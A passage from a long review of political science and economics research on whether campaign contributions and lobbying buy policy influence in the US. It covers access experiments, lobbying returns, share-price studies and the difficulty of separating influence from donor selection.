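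Other data have not settled the matter. Enns cites a study by Eric Brunner, Stephen Ross and Ebonya Washington that compared California legislators' votes on 77 issues with how rich and poor neighbourhoods voted on the same proposals. The study did not find that poorer voters had less representation.

### Evidence from other countries

Researchers have reported that policy also follows the preferences of the better-off in Germany (Lea Elsässer, Svenja Hense and Armin Schäfer), Norway (Ruben Mathisen) and the Netherlands (Wouter Schakel). German and Norwegian parties get much of their income from the state, and private donations play a far smaller part in their campaigns than in American ones. If campaign money explained the American pattern, the pattern should be weaker where such money is scarce, so these findings cast some doubt on that explanation. Mikael Persson and Anders Sundell compared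 many countries and found that policy matched the wishes of the rich only slightly more often than those of the poor.

Enns's criticism also applies to some of this work. Mathisen and Schakel both analysed proposals on which income groups differed, as Gilens had. Other studies used the support of the rich minus the support of the poor as a variable in the regression. If that gap is the only measure of opinion, a coefficient of 0.5 on it is the same as 0.5 for the rich and −0.5 for the poor. Researchers using this method therefore cannot find that officials follow the rich without also finding that they act against the poor. But Enns re-analysed only American data, so it is unclear how much the European results would change.

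By contrast, comparative research on taxes and social spending finds that middle-class influence over these policies has stayed stable while market incomes have become more unequal. It also finds that the rich have had little effect on redistribution beyond what their place in governing coalitions would predict.

So either the European gaps are real and something other than campaign donations can produce them, or they come partly from the method, and the American gap may too. Neither possibility gives much support to the idea that donations caused the American gap.

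### Agreement without payment

A senator might vote to cut taxes on investments because a donor asked for it, because the senator or many constituents own shares, or because the senator believes the cut will help the economy. The law is the same in each case, but the donor's money influenced the vote only in the first. Gilens and Page measured preferences rather than payments, so their results cannot distinguish between these explanations.

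The affluent people in these studies also don't supply most political money. A household at the 90th percentile had an income of just over $155,000 in 2022, which Enns notes is about what two public school teachers in Bakersfield, California, would earn together. Page and Gilens themselves suspect that much of the influence they found belongs to a tiny group of multimillionaires and billionaires. Gelman and Enns think that influence rises steeply towards the very top, but ordinary surveys reach too few people there to test this.

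Officials' own wealth is one plausible alternative to donations as an explanation for why policy would favor the wealthy. Members of Congress are much richer than most of their constituents, and Ansolabehere and colleagues found that members' own leanings explain their votes far better than contributions do. A rich legislator may need no persuading to vote as other rich people would like. Money could still matter earlier, if expensive campaigns discourage people of ordinary means from running.

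Turnout probably explains less. The affluent vote more often, and politicians have reason to pay more attention to people who vote. But if 90% of the richest tenth voted and only 60% of everyone else did, the richest tenth would still cast only about 14% of the votes, far too few to explain why the middle would have no influence at all. Women are more likely to vote than men, yet studies using Gilens's data and his preference-gap method found that policy had no relationship, or even a negative one, with what women wanted. Either voting more did not bring women influence, or, as Enns believes, the method is flawed.

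Shared education fits some of the evidence better. Most officials are graduates, as are many affluent people, so the two groups may agree on subjects where education shapes opinion more than income does. Of the measures that passed with the support of the rich and against the wishes of middle-income people, Branham and colleagues classed 15 as conservative and 8 as liberal. One of the liberal measures expanded access to the abortion pill RU-486. Bashir found that average citizens often opposed foreign aid that the affluent accepted and the government kept providing. It is hard to see either policy as a favour to rich donors, although business had a direct interest in some other policies that the rich supported, such as NAFTA.

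Governments may also favour the rich because they fear that investors will move their money abroad. That fear should matter most for taxes and other economic policies. The rich won 20 of 35 disputes with the middle over economic policy (57%) and 72 of 141 over social issues (51%). The difference is in the expected direction but far too small to be reliable with so few cases. The comparative research on fiscal policy also does not find that global capital has increasingly constrained democratic governments.

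Some of the apparent influence of income may be the influence of party. Lax, Phillips and Zelizer (2019), in *The Party or the Purse?*, examined 49 Senate votes from 2001 to 2015 and concluded that earlier work had overstated the influence of the affluent by paying too little attention to partisanship. Party influence could also make the results depend on the period studied. Republicans held the presidency for 14 of the 22 years in Gilens and Page's data, and Branham and colleagues suggest that the rich did less well under Lyndon Johnson and Barack Obama.

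Some evidence suggests that donations matter as well. *Concentration of Campaign Contributions and the Impact of Wealth on the Political Process* reports that the share of US political contributions coming from the wealthy has grown almost fivefold, and that politicians who receive more of this money are more likely to vote in line with wealthy people's interests. The paper argues that the money helps cause those votes, although donors also tend to choose politicians who already agree with them. Gilens and Page's data cannot show whether the growth in large donations has made policy more unequal, because their surveys end in 2002, eight years before the first super PACs.

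## The view that money buys access and works best out of sight

Researchers who hold the third view accept that donations seldom change a legislator's vote on a prominent bill. They look for the effect of money before the vote, in who gets a hearing and which problems a legislator's staff have time for. They also look for it in agencies that few voters follow.

### Lobbying as help for allies

Studies since the 1960s have found that lobbyists mostly lobby legislators who already agree with them. If they were buying votes, they should concentrate on legislators who are undecided or opposed. Hall and Deardorff (2006), in *Lobbying as Legislative Subsidy*, explain this pattern by treating lobbying as free help. A legislator cares about many issues and has too few staff to work on them all. A lobbyist specialises in a few issues, and can supply research, draft amendments and count how colleagues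 plan to vote. The legislator's opinions stay the same, but she gets more done on an issue she already cared about.

Suppose a senator's office has 100 staff hours a week and spends 20 of them on crop insurance. A farm lobbyist writes a speech for the senator, which saves the office 10 hours. If the staff divide the saved time the same way, crop insurance gains two hours and other issues gain eight. The same speech would add six hours in an office that already spent 60% of its time on crop insurance, so the lobbyist gains more by helping a stronger ally.

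Lobbyists can do better still by offering help that an office can use only if it also puts in its own time. Suppose the farm lobbyist works an hour for every hour the staff spend on crop insurance, and the senator responds by moving five staff hours to it from other issues. The staff then spend 25 hours on crop insurance instead of 20, and the lobbyist adds another 25, for a total of 50. Hall and Deardorff call this a matching grant and think most lobbying resembles it.

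Their theory and vote-buying lead to different predictions:

| | Vote-buying | Help for allies |
|---|---|---|
| Whom lobbyists approach | Undecided legislators and opponents | Their strongest allies, especially committee and party leaders |
| What lobbying changes | Votes | How much work legislators do on the issue |
| Groups with no donations or voters to offer | Get little access | Get access to legislators who share their aims |
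| Risk of a broken promise | High, since no court would enforce the deal | Low, since both sides want the same thing |

Several facts fit the second column better. Legislators regularly ask think tanks such as the Cato Institute to testify, though few such groups have a PAC. Some vote-buying studies also find prices so low that they are hard to believe. Thomas Stratmann's estimates for the 1985 farm bill imply that farm PACs won votes by giving an extra $180, which almost any opponent could have matched.

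Hall and Deardorff expect lobbyists to try to change a legislator's mind when the legislator has weak views, a public vote will decide the issue, and the result is in doubt. They think these conditions seldom occur together, because committees and private negotiations settle much of what goes into a bill.

If lobbyists mainly help legislators who already agree with them, studies of votes in Congress will find little effect of money even when lobbying matters a great deal, because those legislators would have voted the same way without help. The near-zero effects that Ansolabehere and colleagues found are therefore compatible with this view. The view also doesn't require legislators to be corrupt, since each can honestly pursue her own priorities while the ones that well-funded groups share get more of Congress's time.

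This view predicts no effect on votes, so it has to be tested on other outcomes. In *Protection by Covariance*, Serlin and You (2026) used American tariffs from 1989 to 2016. They reasoned that a legislator who gets a lot of help from lobbyists gains influence over trade policy in general, and can use it for every industry in her district. A glove factory that never lobbies could then get a higher tariff because a steel mill in the same district lobbies.

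Serlin and You measured how much each manufacturing industry shared congressional districts with other industries that were likely to lobby. A two-standard-deviation increase in this measure, which is a large difference between industries, was associated with a tariff increase equal to 17% or 24% of the average tariff, depending on how they measured tariffs. They found similar effects when new district boundaries changed which industries shared a representative, which is stronger evidence because the factories had not moved or changed size.

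Earlier studies found little effect from lobbying, and some concluded that governments cared over 70 times more about general welfare than about contributions. They may have found so little because they compared industries that lobbied with industries that did not. If the steel mill's lobbying also raises the tariff on gloves, that comparison misses part of its effect. However, Serlin and You could not observe lobbying contacts directly, so they inferred them from lobbyists' personal donations. And a representative with several threatened industries in her district might work harder on tariffs even without a lobbyist's help.

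### Who gets a meeting

Hall and Deardorff suggest that a campaign contribution may help a lobbyist get a call returned. Comparing donors with non-donors cannot easily test this, because donors tend to give to politicians who would have met them anyway. Kalla and Broockman, in *Campaign Contributions Facilitate Access to Congressional Officials* (2016), avoided this problem with a randomised experiment.

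In the summer of 2013, CREDO Action, a liberal campaign group, was seeking support for a bill to ban a chemical. It emailed the offices of 191 House members, all from one party, who had not yet cosponsored the bill, asking each to meet about a dozen of the group's members who lived in the district. All of the group's members in question had donated to political campaigns. The requests were the same except that the emails to 64 randomly chosen offices called them "local campaign donors", while the other 127 called them "local constituents".

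| Most senior person who agreed to meet | Described as constituents | Described as donors |
|---|---|---|
| Member of Congress | 2.4% | 7.8% |
| Chief of staff or above | 2.4% | 12.5% |
| Legislative director, deputy chief of staff or above | 5.5% | 18.8% |
| Anyone in the office | 43.3% | 48.4% |

Donors were only slightly more likely to get a meeting, and that difference could easily be chance. But they were over three times as likely to meet a senior official. Only eight offices offered donors a meeting with the member or chief of staff, and only three offered constituents one, though a gap this large would arise by chance less than 1% of the time. The evidence on meetings with members themselves is weaker, with five for donors and three for constituents.

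The emails did not say who had received the donations, so the offices were not simply rewarding their own donors. They may have hoped for future contributions, or assumed that donors knew or cared more about the issue. Someone who hands a large cheque to the member in person would probably get a warmer response.

The experiment provides almost no evidence about policy. The House never voted on the bill, and only nine of the 191 members cosponsored it during the study, including some who had never answered the email. The two groups cosponsored at the same rate, but with so few cosponsors the experiment could not have detected even a fairly large effect on members' decisions.

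In *Do political donors have greater access to government officials?*, Jenkins, Landgrave and Martinez ran an experiment with public records requests to municipalities in five states and found no evidence that donors had greater access. One likely reason is that the law requires officials to answer records requests, whereas a congressional office can choose whom to meet.

### What clients pay for

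Lobbyists' earnings suggest that their clients value access too. Bombardini and Trebbi describe research by Jordi Blanes i Vidal, Mirko Draca and Christian Fons-Rosen on lobbyists who had once worked for a US senator. When the senator left Congress, these lobbyists' revenue immediately fell by about a quarter. Their knowledge of policy had not changed, so clients must have been paying partly for their connection to the senator.

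Bombardini and Trebbi reached a similar conclusion in earlier work with Marianne Bertrand. When a politician moved to a committee on an unrelated subject, lobbyists connected to that politician usually began lobbying on the new subject too. A lobbyist who sold only health care expertise would have no reason to start lobbying on defence. The three researchers found that clients also paid for expertise, but that connections were particularly lucrative.

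Lobbying firms also gain when their own staff go into government. *Lobbyists into Government* (Egerod and McCrain, 2023) identified 815 lobbyists who did so between 2001 and 2020. Their former firms' revenue rose by 36% on average, or about $320,000 a year, compared with similar firms. The increase was about 40% when the lobbyist joined a congressional office and about 20% when they joined an agency. The firms did not attract more clients, so the extra money came from those they already had.

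None of this proves that the connections change policy. A company might pay well for early warning of a new regulation so that it can prepare, even if it cannot stop the regulation. Clients may also overestimate what their lobbyists can do, and the lobbyists have no reason to correct them.

### Whether the richer side wins

If access and expertise bring influence, the side with more money should win more often. In *Lobbying and Policy Change* (2009), Frank Baumgartner and colleagues examined 98 issues on which lobbyists were active in Washington. About 60% of the lobbying campaigns failed to change policy. Differences in resources explained less than 5% of the difference between success and failure.

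This is strong evidence against the idea that the side with the bigger budget usually wins, but weaker evidence that money has no influence, partly because groups often spend most when they are in trouble. A company that expects to lose a tax break may hire ten lobbyists, while one whose tax break is safe hires none. Spending could then have little relationship with success even if every lobbyist helped.

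The strength of the status quo is also hard to interpret. Suppose an industry won a tax break 20 years ago through heavy lobbying, and reformers now try to repeal it and fail. A study of the current fight would record no policy change and perhaps very little industry spending, even though the industry's money had produced the law. If wealthy groups won more of the earlier fights, resistance to change protects their gains. But it also protects programmes that many of them dislike, such as Social Security, so it does not always favour the rich.

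### Quiet politics

An average across 98 issues could also hide large differences between obscure and prominent ones. The political scientist Pepper Culpepper argues that business influence depends heavily on an issue's salience, meaning how much it matters to the average voter compared with other political issues. He calls the politics of low-salience issues "quiet politics".

Culpepper (2011), in *Quiet Politics and Business Power*, compared the rules on corporate control in France, Germany, the Netherlands and Japan, especially those on hostile takeovers, in which a buyer acquires a company against its managers' wishes. These rules matter a great deal to managers, but most voters have never thought about them. The four countries ended up with different rules, but in each the managers of large companies got the rules they wanted, often against strong political opposition. Culpepper attributes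 their success to lobbying capacity and to legislators' deference to their expertise, and thinks campaign donations mattered much less.

A review of the book, *Quiet politics* (2011), describes how this worked in the Netherlands. In 1997 a former chief executive chaired the Peters Committee, which was to write a voluntary code of good corporate governance. Companies, pension funds and the stock exchange had seats on it, but unions did not. Dutch companies mostly ignored its 40 recommendations. The reform failed, but managers benefited because they kept their defences against takeovers.

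The theory predicts that the same companies will do worse once the public starts paying attention. *Quiet Politics in Tumultuous Times* (Culpepper 2021) gives examples from Switzerland, where voters decide many questions directly. Business was united on executive pay and immigration but lost popular votes on both. It won a vote on an inheritance tax after presenting the tax as a threat to small and medium-sized firms. So business can still win when the public is paying attention, but it has to persuade voters as well as officials. Danish unions have also used quiet politics successfully.

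Culpepper's cases probably overstate the effect of public attention. Obscure issues often become prominent because of a scandal, such as the collapse of the energy company Enron, which put accounting firms' conflicts of interest in the news. A scandal makes voters pay attention, but it also gives legislators new evidence against the companies, so it is hard to know how much each contributed to the companies' defeat.

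It is also unclear how much of this influence money can buy. Anyone with enough money can hire lobbyists, but legislators defer to managers partly because managers run the companies the rules cover. A rich outsider might not get the same deference, however much they spend.

### Influence without a visible sponsor

Companies can also pay for influence in ways that are hard to trace. Bertrand, Bombardini and colleagues (2020), in *Tax-Exempt Lobbying*, estimate that 6.3% of large American corporations' charitable giving may be politically motivated, which would be 2.5 times what the companies' PACs give in a year. They base the estimate on their finding that corporate foundations' giving follows the same political pattern as PAC contributions.

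Charitable gifts may also affect what regulators hear. Before a US agency adopts a rule, it normally has to publish a draft and consider comments from the public. Regulators may give extra weight to a charity or research group that agrees with a company, because they assume that it is independent. Bertrand, Bombardini and colleagues (2021), in *Hall of Mirrors*, compared comments from 2003 to 2016 with the tax records of foundations linked to large companies, and found three patterns:

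- A nonprofit was 76% more likely to comment on the same rule as a company if the company's foundation had given it money in the previous year.
- Its comments were also more similar to the company's than other nonprofits' comments were, especially in the year after a gift.
- When a recent recipient had commented too, the agency's discussion of the final rule was closer in wording to the company's comment.

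The least flattering explanation is that some nonprofits sell their opinions. In one case the researchers describe, the Coca-Cola Foundation gave $1 million to an association of children's dentists. The association had called soft drinks "a significant factor" in tooth decay, but around the time of the gift it began to call the evidence "unclear".

Companies may instead find nonprofits that already agree with them and pay for them to speak up, much as lobbyists help friendly legislators. This explanation seems incomplete, because the same nonprofit's comments were more similar to the company's just after a gift than at other times. But the company could have chosen to give when the two happened to agree. Even then, a regulator who did not know about the gift could mistake paid support for independent agreement.

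The similarity in wording suggests that the companies got more of the regulator's attention. It does not show that they got the rules they wanted, because an agency can discuss a company's argument at length and then reject it. Still, attention may matter more than a donation at some stages of policymaking. *Hall of Mirrors* cites a study by Geoffrey Lorenz of bills introduced in Congress between 2005 and 2014. Committees were more likely to consider bills backed by diverse interests, but the size of those interests' PAC contributions made no apparent difference.

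Very rich individuals also often keep their political aims quiet. Benjamin Page, Jason Seawright and Matthew Lacombe, in *Billionaires and Stealth Politics* (2018), searched for public statements by the 100 wealthiest Americans over about ten years. About 97% had said nothing about Social Security policy, though many had given money to politicians who wanted unpopular cuts to benefits. Some of these donors may have stayed silent to avoid a public fight. Others may have had no particular views on Social Security and backed these politicians because of taxes or regulation.

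## Telling influence from selection

Whether a donor changes a politician's mind or backs one who already agrees, the public record shows a contribution followed by a friendly vote. Researchers therefore have to separate influence from selection, the tendency of donors to give to politicians who agree with them or are likely to win.

Suppose that 100 races each have a favourite and an underdog, that the favourites win 90 of them, and that campaign spending changes nobody's vote. Donors want to be on good terms with the winner and can read the polls, so each favourite raises $1 million and each underdog $200,000. The bigger spender then wins 90% of the time, and the correlation between money and winning across the 200 candidates is 0.8. An underdog who raised another $800,000 would still win only 10% of the time, though an adviser who trusted that correlation might expect an even chance.

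Weak incumbents create the opposite error, because they spend all they can raise while popular ones hardly need to campaign. LegBranch's *The who, what, when, where, and why of congressional campaign spending* reports that average spending is about five times higher in toss-up House races than in safe ones. If safe incumbents spent $1 million and won 65% of the vote, while threatened ones spent $3 million and won 51%, each extra $1 million would seem to lower an incumbent's vote share by 7 points.

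The order of events does not separate influence from selection either, because money given after a vote may still have influenced it. The economists Randall Kroszner and Thomas Stratmann found that banking groups contributed to members of the House Banking Committee who had repeatedly voted their way, and that insurers and securities firms did the same for their own supporters, according to American Banker's *Special Interests Created a Logjam On Glass-Steagall, Economists Say*. These donors may have wanted to keep their allies in office, or the members may have voted as they did because they expected a reward.

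Much of the money is also missing from the data, and the gaps are not random. Bombardini and Trebbi note that companies may avoid public contributions for fear of customer boycotts or a backlash from their workers, and use less traceable methods. AARP, the powerful lobby for older Americans, gives candidates nothing. Denes, Scanlon and Schulz (2022) found in *Disclosure in Democracy* that dark money tends to arrive just before an election and to support candidates in competitive races. Studies that omit dark money therefore undercount spending most in the races where money is most likely to matter.

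Striking results are easier to publish, so a chance finding that money matters is more likely to be published than a sound finding that it does not. For *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections*, Kalla and Broockman (2017) asked other researchers for their campaign experiments and learned of at least five that had found no effect and that nobody had written up.

### Campaign spending and votes

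In the 1970s the political scientist Gary Jacobson found that challengers for House seats won more votes when they spent more, while incumbents seemed to gain little from spending. Donald Green and Jonathan Krasno objected that this underestimated the effect of incumbents' spending, because incumbents spend most when they are in danger of losing. They estimated each incumbent's spending from what he had spent in the previous election, before the current threat arose. This removes only part of the problem, because an incumbent who is always weak will spend heavily in both elections. In a 1990 reply, Jacobson criticised their model and presented new evidence for his original finding.

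Challengers' spending has a selection problem too. In *Using Repeat Challengers to Estimate the Effect of Campaign Spending on Election Outcomes*, Levitt (1994) pointed out that a talented challenger attracts both votes and donors, so the two will rise together even if the money has no effect. He therefore studied House elections in which the same two candidates met more than once. If a challenger spent $200,000 the first time and $500,000 the second, Levitt could compare the change in her vote with the change in her spending. Her talent, her opponent's talent and the character of the district were the same in both elections, so they could not explain the change in her vote.

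The estimated effect of challengers' spending fell to about a tenth of what earlier studies had found. Levitt concluded that spending had an extremely small effect on election outcomes, whichever candidate spent the money. The remaining bias probably inflates the estimate, since donors would give more to a rematch that looked winnable, and this makes such a small estimate more convincing. But rematches are unusual because voters already know both candidates, so they may learn less from advertising than they would about a newcomer.

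Alan Gerber also tried to remove selection, in *Estimating the Effect of Campaign Spending on Senate Election Outcomes Using Instrumental Variables* (1998), and got a very different answer. He used instruments, which are factors that change how much candidates spend but should not affect the vote in any other way. He found that in an average Senate election the incumbent's spending advantage raised the incumbent's vote share by 6%, enough to decide many races. This result depends on the assumption about the instruments, which nobody can fully test.

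Experiments avoid that assumption. A campaign lists the voters it wants to persuade, a random draw decides which of them it contacts, and researchers then compare how the two groups vote. A candidate's popularity cannot explain a difference between the groups, and neither can an opponent's advertising, because the opponent doesn't know who is in which group. Kalla and Broockman, who also ran the experiment on donors' access to Congress, pooled 40 such studies, a few of which relied on natural experiments instead of a random draw:

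| Election and timing | Average effect on support (percentage points) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| General election, contact in the last two months | 0.13 | −0.29 to 0.55 |
| General election, earlier contact, measured at once | 2.13 | −0.20 to 4.45 |
| General election, earlier contact, measured later | −0.59 | −2.52 to 1.35 |
| Primary | 4.51 | −1.40 to 10.42 |
| Ballot measure | 3.23 | 1.44 to 5.03 |

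The best estimate is that a campaign persuades one voter for every 800 it contacts late in a general election. Contacting 100,000 people would then gain a candidate about 125 votes, or move the margin by 250 if those 125 voters would otherwise have chosen her opponent. At the optimistic end of the range, one in 175, the margin would move by about 1,100 votes. Either shift could change the result only in a very close race.

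Kalla and Broockman added nine studies of their own from 2015 and 2016, working with an organisation that canvasses door to door. In most of them, canvassers gave some voters a political message and others an unrelated one, and surveys then tracked both groups. In Ohio's 2016 Senate race, canvassing in late August and early September won support for the Democrat, but the gain had disappeared by election day. The same organisation moved support by about 11 points in Philadelphia's 2015 Democratic primary for mayor, so the Ohio result was not simply due to poor canvassing.

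Kalla and Broockman favour the explanation that party labels settle most people's choice in a general election. Voters deciding a primary or ballot measure have no such label to guide them, so a campaign can tell them something they will use. However, only the ballot measure estimate is clearly different from zero. The primary studies vary so much that their average is very uncertain.

Some of the pooled experiments were Gerber's own tests of campaign mail. According to J-PAL, a research centre that promotes randomised trials, incumbents' mail had no effect on their vote share in three general elections but raised their margin by 2.7% in a congressional primary. Challengers' spending was effective, roughly as Jacobson had found.

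The experiments provide less evidence about the advertising on which super PACs spend heavily. Only two of the late general election estimates concern television, and neither is precise enough to rule out an effect of a point or two. Kalla and Broockman also tested one contact at a time, rather than comparing a whole campaign with none. A candidate without any money might never become known to voters. Money can also raise turnout. In North Carolina in 2016, the same canvassers increased it by nearly two points.

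### Contributions and legislators' votes

Stratmann used two-stage least squares, a form of the instrument method, to address the selection problem in his studies of farm subsidies, including the 1985 sugar vote. He described this approach in a court declaration posted by the Campaign Legal Center. In one study, he estimated that without contributions, farm interests would have lost two of the ten votes he examined.

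Stratmann's later paper, *Can Special Interests Buy Congressional Votes?* (2002), needed no such instrument because it compared House votes in 1991 and 1998 on repealing the Glass-Steagall Act, the Depression-era law that separated commercial banking from investment banking. A member who believed in deregulation would have voted for repeal both times whatever the banks gave him, so his beliefs cannot explain a change in his vote. Stratmann asked whether contributions from the industries involved had also risen or fallen for members who switched sides.

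Changes in contributions were associated with changes in votes, and money from rival industries partly cancelled out. A study that counted only one side's money would therefore have underestimated the effect of that money. Junior members responded more to contributions than senior ones, perhaps because they had made fewer commitments on the issue.

Comparing each member's votes on the two bills controls for lasting beliefs, but a member's beliefs could have changed between the votes. A member who came to favour repeal in 1995 for his own reasons would have attracted bank money and then voted for repeal in 1998. The industry also changed in those seven years and the bills differed, so some members may have switched because they were voting on a different question.

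Ansolabehere and colleagues made the same kind of comparison with the Chamber of Commerce scores and found almost no effect. The results may differ because the scores covered many prominent bills, whereas Stratmann looked at one technical question on which a few industries had a great deal at stake and most voters had no opinion. His result fits the "quiet politics" argument, but it comes from a single issue, chosen because interest groups were fighting over it.

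### Contributions and company value

Researchers can use share prices to measure benefits that never appear in a recorded vote. Suppose a friendly senator would be worth $10 million to a company, and investors think her race is a coin toss. The company's market value already includes $5 million for the chance that she wins. A win adds $5 million and a loss removes $5 million, so the difference between the two outcomes is the full $10 million that having her in office is worth.

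Researchers compare the value of companies that backed narrow winners with the value of companies that backed narrow losers. Economists call this a regression discontinuity design because researchers look for a jump in company value at the vote share a candidate needs to win. The method works only if nobody can control the election result precisely, as Eggers, Fowler and colleagues explain in *On the Validity of the Regression Discontinuity Design for Estimating Electoral Effects*.

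Akey (2015), in *Valuing Changes in Political Networks*, used special elections to Congress, which fill seats that fall vacant mid-term. They take place on different days, so investors are not reacting to hundreds of other results at once. After adjusting for wider market movements, he found that returns were 3% higher for companies that had backed the winner than for those that had backed the loser. A 2013 draft by Akey covers 13 special elections decided by five points or less, with contributions from 97 companies. The gap there ranged from 1.7% to 6.8%, depending on the statistical model. He found no gap in special elections with a clear winner, whose outcome investors could have foreseen.

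Fowler, Garro and Spenkuch (2020) found almost no effect on share prices in a much larger sample. Their data covered nearly 150,000 contributions to candidates in 18,744 races for Congress, governor and state legislatures between 1980 and 2010, according to Kellogg Insight's *When Corporations Donate to Candidates, Are They Buying Influence?* (2017). A narrow win for a candidate raised the donor company's share price by 0.05%, which could easily be chance. In their summary for the Cato Institute, they say they can rule out a gain above 0.3%. They also found no effect in Senate races alone or in governor's races alone.

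The elections themselves may explain part of the disagreement. On a general election day, a company may have backed dozens of candidates, and control of Congress may change hands, so the effect of any one race is hard to see. But that noise should mostly average out over thousands of races, and it is already reflected in the 0.3% limit, which is a tenth of Akey's 3%.

Chance is a more likely explanation. Akey studied 97 companies, but their results all depended on the outcomes of 13 elections, so they were not 97 independent tests. If several companies that backed one loser were banks, and bank shares fell that week for some other reason, the fall would look like an effect of the candidate's defeat. Akey did check that no single election accounted for his result. Even so, in a small sample only a large estimate can be statistically significant, so published estimates tend to be too large.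 *No, I don’t believe that claim based on regression discontinuity analysis that …* (2020) discusses an extreme case, a published finding that was statistically significant but hard to believe: winning a close election made US governors live five to ten years longer.

Akey's draft also cites a study with nearly the same design, which looked at companies whose directors had been to school with a candidate. Those companies lost value when the candidate narrowly won. The effect changes sign depending on how a connection is defined, so these results do not suggest a large, general benefit.

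The larger study is better evidence about the average contribution, but it does not show that contributions are a bad investment. The median company was worth about $1 billion and gave $3,750 per election cycle. A 0.3% gain in its value would be worth $3 million, or 800 times the contribution, yet would be too small to distinguish from zero in this study. The result therefore rules out large effects on company value but does not resolve Tullock's puzzle.

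A clear gain would not prove that the money bought anything either. The winner of a close election is nearly random, but companies still choose whom to support. John Thune, who narrowly won a Senate seat in 2004, had spent two years as a lobbyist for a railway company, which also contributed to his campaign. In his first year he added a provision to a transport bill that let the company apply for nearly $2.5 billion in federal funding, though the government later rejected the application. The company's shareholders had reason to welcome his win, but he probably would have taken its side without the contribution. Akey thinks the gains he found are too large to come from a few thousand dollars, and treats contributions as a sign of a wider relationship. The companies he studied spent an average of $19 on lobbying for each dollar they gave to a sitting member of Congress.

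### Influence that these comparisons miss

Most of these methods would miss the threats that Chamon and Kaplan describe. If a member votes as a bank wants for ten years out of fear, neither the contributions she receives nor her votes change, and Stratmann's comparison would show no effect. Share prices could also miss the threat. If both candidates in a race fear the same company, it will get what it wants whoever wins, so the result would not move its share price. In Akey's draft, companies that had given to both candidates saw no significant change in their value. He concludes that investors had already counted on these companies' connections, not that the connections were worthless.

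Studies of votes also miss money that keeps a question from coming to a vote. Kroszner and Stratmann argued that contributions from rival financial groups helped deadlock the House Banking Committee, and that this was why Congress failed to reform Glass-Steagall for more than two decades. If they were right, much of the money's effect came in years when the House did not vote on repeal. Share prices should in principle capture more of this effect, because investors care whether an official can stop a bill before a vote as well as whether she votes against it.

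Comparing companies cannot detect a benefit they all share. If corporate donations as a whole led Congress to cut the corporate tax rate, companies would gain whether they backed winners, backed losers or gave nothing. *Campaign Finance Regulations and the Return on Investment from Contributions* comes closer to testing for collective benefits. It examines share prices around major decisions on campaign finance rules that affected hundreds of millions of dollars in corporate giving, and finds no apparent effect on the companies concerned. That is evidence against large returns to donors as a group. But a benefit to every company would appear only as a movement in the whole market, which would be very hard to separate from the effects of other news that day.

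Deaths of major donors provide a test that does not depend on how much the donor gave. In a National Bureau of Economic Research working paper, Battaglini and colleagues found that a top donor's death reduced a candidate's chance of winning later elections. Candidates who won became more aligned with their party and concentrated on fewer policy areas. The size of the donor's own contributions did not explain these effects, which were stronger for prominent donors and seemed to come from their fundraising and social networks. A rich person who can persuade 50 friends to give may therefore matter far more than his recorded donations suggest. The changes in behaviour are harder to interpret, since a legislator who moves closer to her party after a donor dies may previously have been following the donor's wishes, or may now need the party's money.

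## What firms earn from lobbying

The most quoted estimate of what companies earn from lobbying is a return of 22,000%. It comes from Alexander, Mazza and Scholz's *Measuring Rates of Return for Lobbying Expenditures* (2009), which studied a tax break in the American Jobs Creation Act of 2004. At the time, American companies owed tax of up to 35% on their foreign profits, but only when they brought the money home, so many left it abroad. The act let them bring it home during a one-time tax holiday and pay no more than 5.25%.

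Companies spent $283 million on lobbying and saved about $62 billion in tax, or roughly $220 for each dollar spent, according to Perry's *$283M Lobbying Cost; $62B Benefit; ROI = 22,000%* (2009). The drugmaker Eli Lilly spent $8.52 million and gained more than $2 billion, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Why do firms lobby?* (2009). Mazza told the newspaper that nobody knew whether such returns were normal, because the direct benefit of lobbying is usually impossible to estimate.

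Dividing the value of a tax break by the cost of lobbying for it gives an average return, and it credits lobbying with the whole benefit, as if the break had no chance of passing otherwise. Suppose a tax break would be worth $100 million to a company. The break has a 30% chance of passing if the company spends nothing on lobbying, 34% if it spends $1 million, and 35% if it spends $2 million. The company spends $2 million and the break passes.

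| Measure | Calculation | Result per dollar |
|---|---|---|
| Whole benefit divided by whole cost | $100 million ÷ $2 million | $50 |
| Gain from lobbying at all | 5% of $100 million ÷ $2 million | $2.50 |
| Gain from the second $1 million | 1% of $100 million ÷ $1 million | $1 |

Alexander and colleagues' method would give the $50 figure. A company deciding whether to lobby at all needs the $2.50 figure, which is a return of 150% after costs. If it already lobbies and is considering a larger budget, it needs the marginal return, the gain from one more dollar. In this example the second million only breaks even, so the company has no reason to spend a third.

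The 2004 tax holiday would probably have had a fair chance of passing with much less lobbying. Chen, Gunny and Ramanna (2014) describe its origins in *Return on political investment in the American Jobs Creation Act of 2004*. The World Trade Organization had ruled an American export subsidy illegal, and repealing it would save the Treasury about $50 billion. With an election coming, Congress was ready to return the money to business in some form. More than 50 multinationals formed a coalition to ask for the tax holiday, while exporters with few foreign profits asked for a tax break on domestic production. Congress put both in the act.

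A company with foreign profits could also use the lower rate even if it hadn't lobbied, so unless its own spending changed the decision, it could have left the lobbying to others. The 22,000% return also comes from a campaign that succeeded. In 2011 Apple, Cisco, Google and Microsoft joined a coalition for a second tax holiday. The coalition spent $760,000 for no return and gave up the following March because Congress wasn't interested.

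Chen and colleagues compared 511 companies that had PACs and foreign operations, trying to separate lobbying for the tax holiday from lobbying on other issues. They used the ideology of the member of Congress to whom each company had given most in the past as an instrument for lobbying spending. Their theory was that a company with a conservative ally needs to spend less to win a tax cut. For a company of median size, an extra $1 million of lobbying for the holiday was associated with $32.35 million in tax savings, but the instrument failed a standard test of strength. When they used total lobbying instead, the instrument passed the test, and the estimate was $7.21 million in tax savings per extra $1 million.

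That return is a thirtieth of the famous ratio, and it falls further as spending rises. The researchers related tax savings to the cube root of lobbying, so a company would have to spend $8 million to double its savings to $14.4 million, or $1.80 per dollar. They chose the cube root because political spending is very unevenly distributed, so the falling returns were assumed rather than found. They call their estimates upper bounds because companies may also have lobbied for the holiday in earlier years. Companies with more cash abroad also had more reason to lobby and more to bring home, and the instrument removes this problem only if an ally's ideology is otherwise unrelated to a company's foreign cash.

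*Lobbying and Taxes* (Richter, Samphantharak and Timmons, 2009) examines taxes more generally, using all US companies with public accounts. Companies that lobbied more in one year paid a lower effective tax rate (tax as a share of profits) the next. For the average company that lobbied, a 1% increase in spending appeared to lower the rate by 0.5 to 1.6 percentage points. The direction of this result is easier to believe than its size. The estimate can hold only for very small increases, if at all, because at the same pace a 25% increase in spending would cut the rate by 12.5 to 40 points, when the full federal rate was 35%.

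### Small changes in a law's chances

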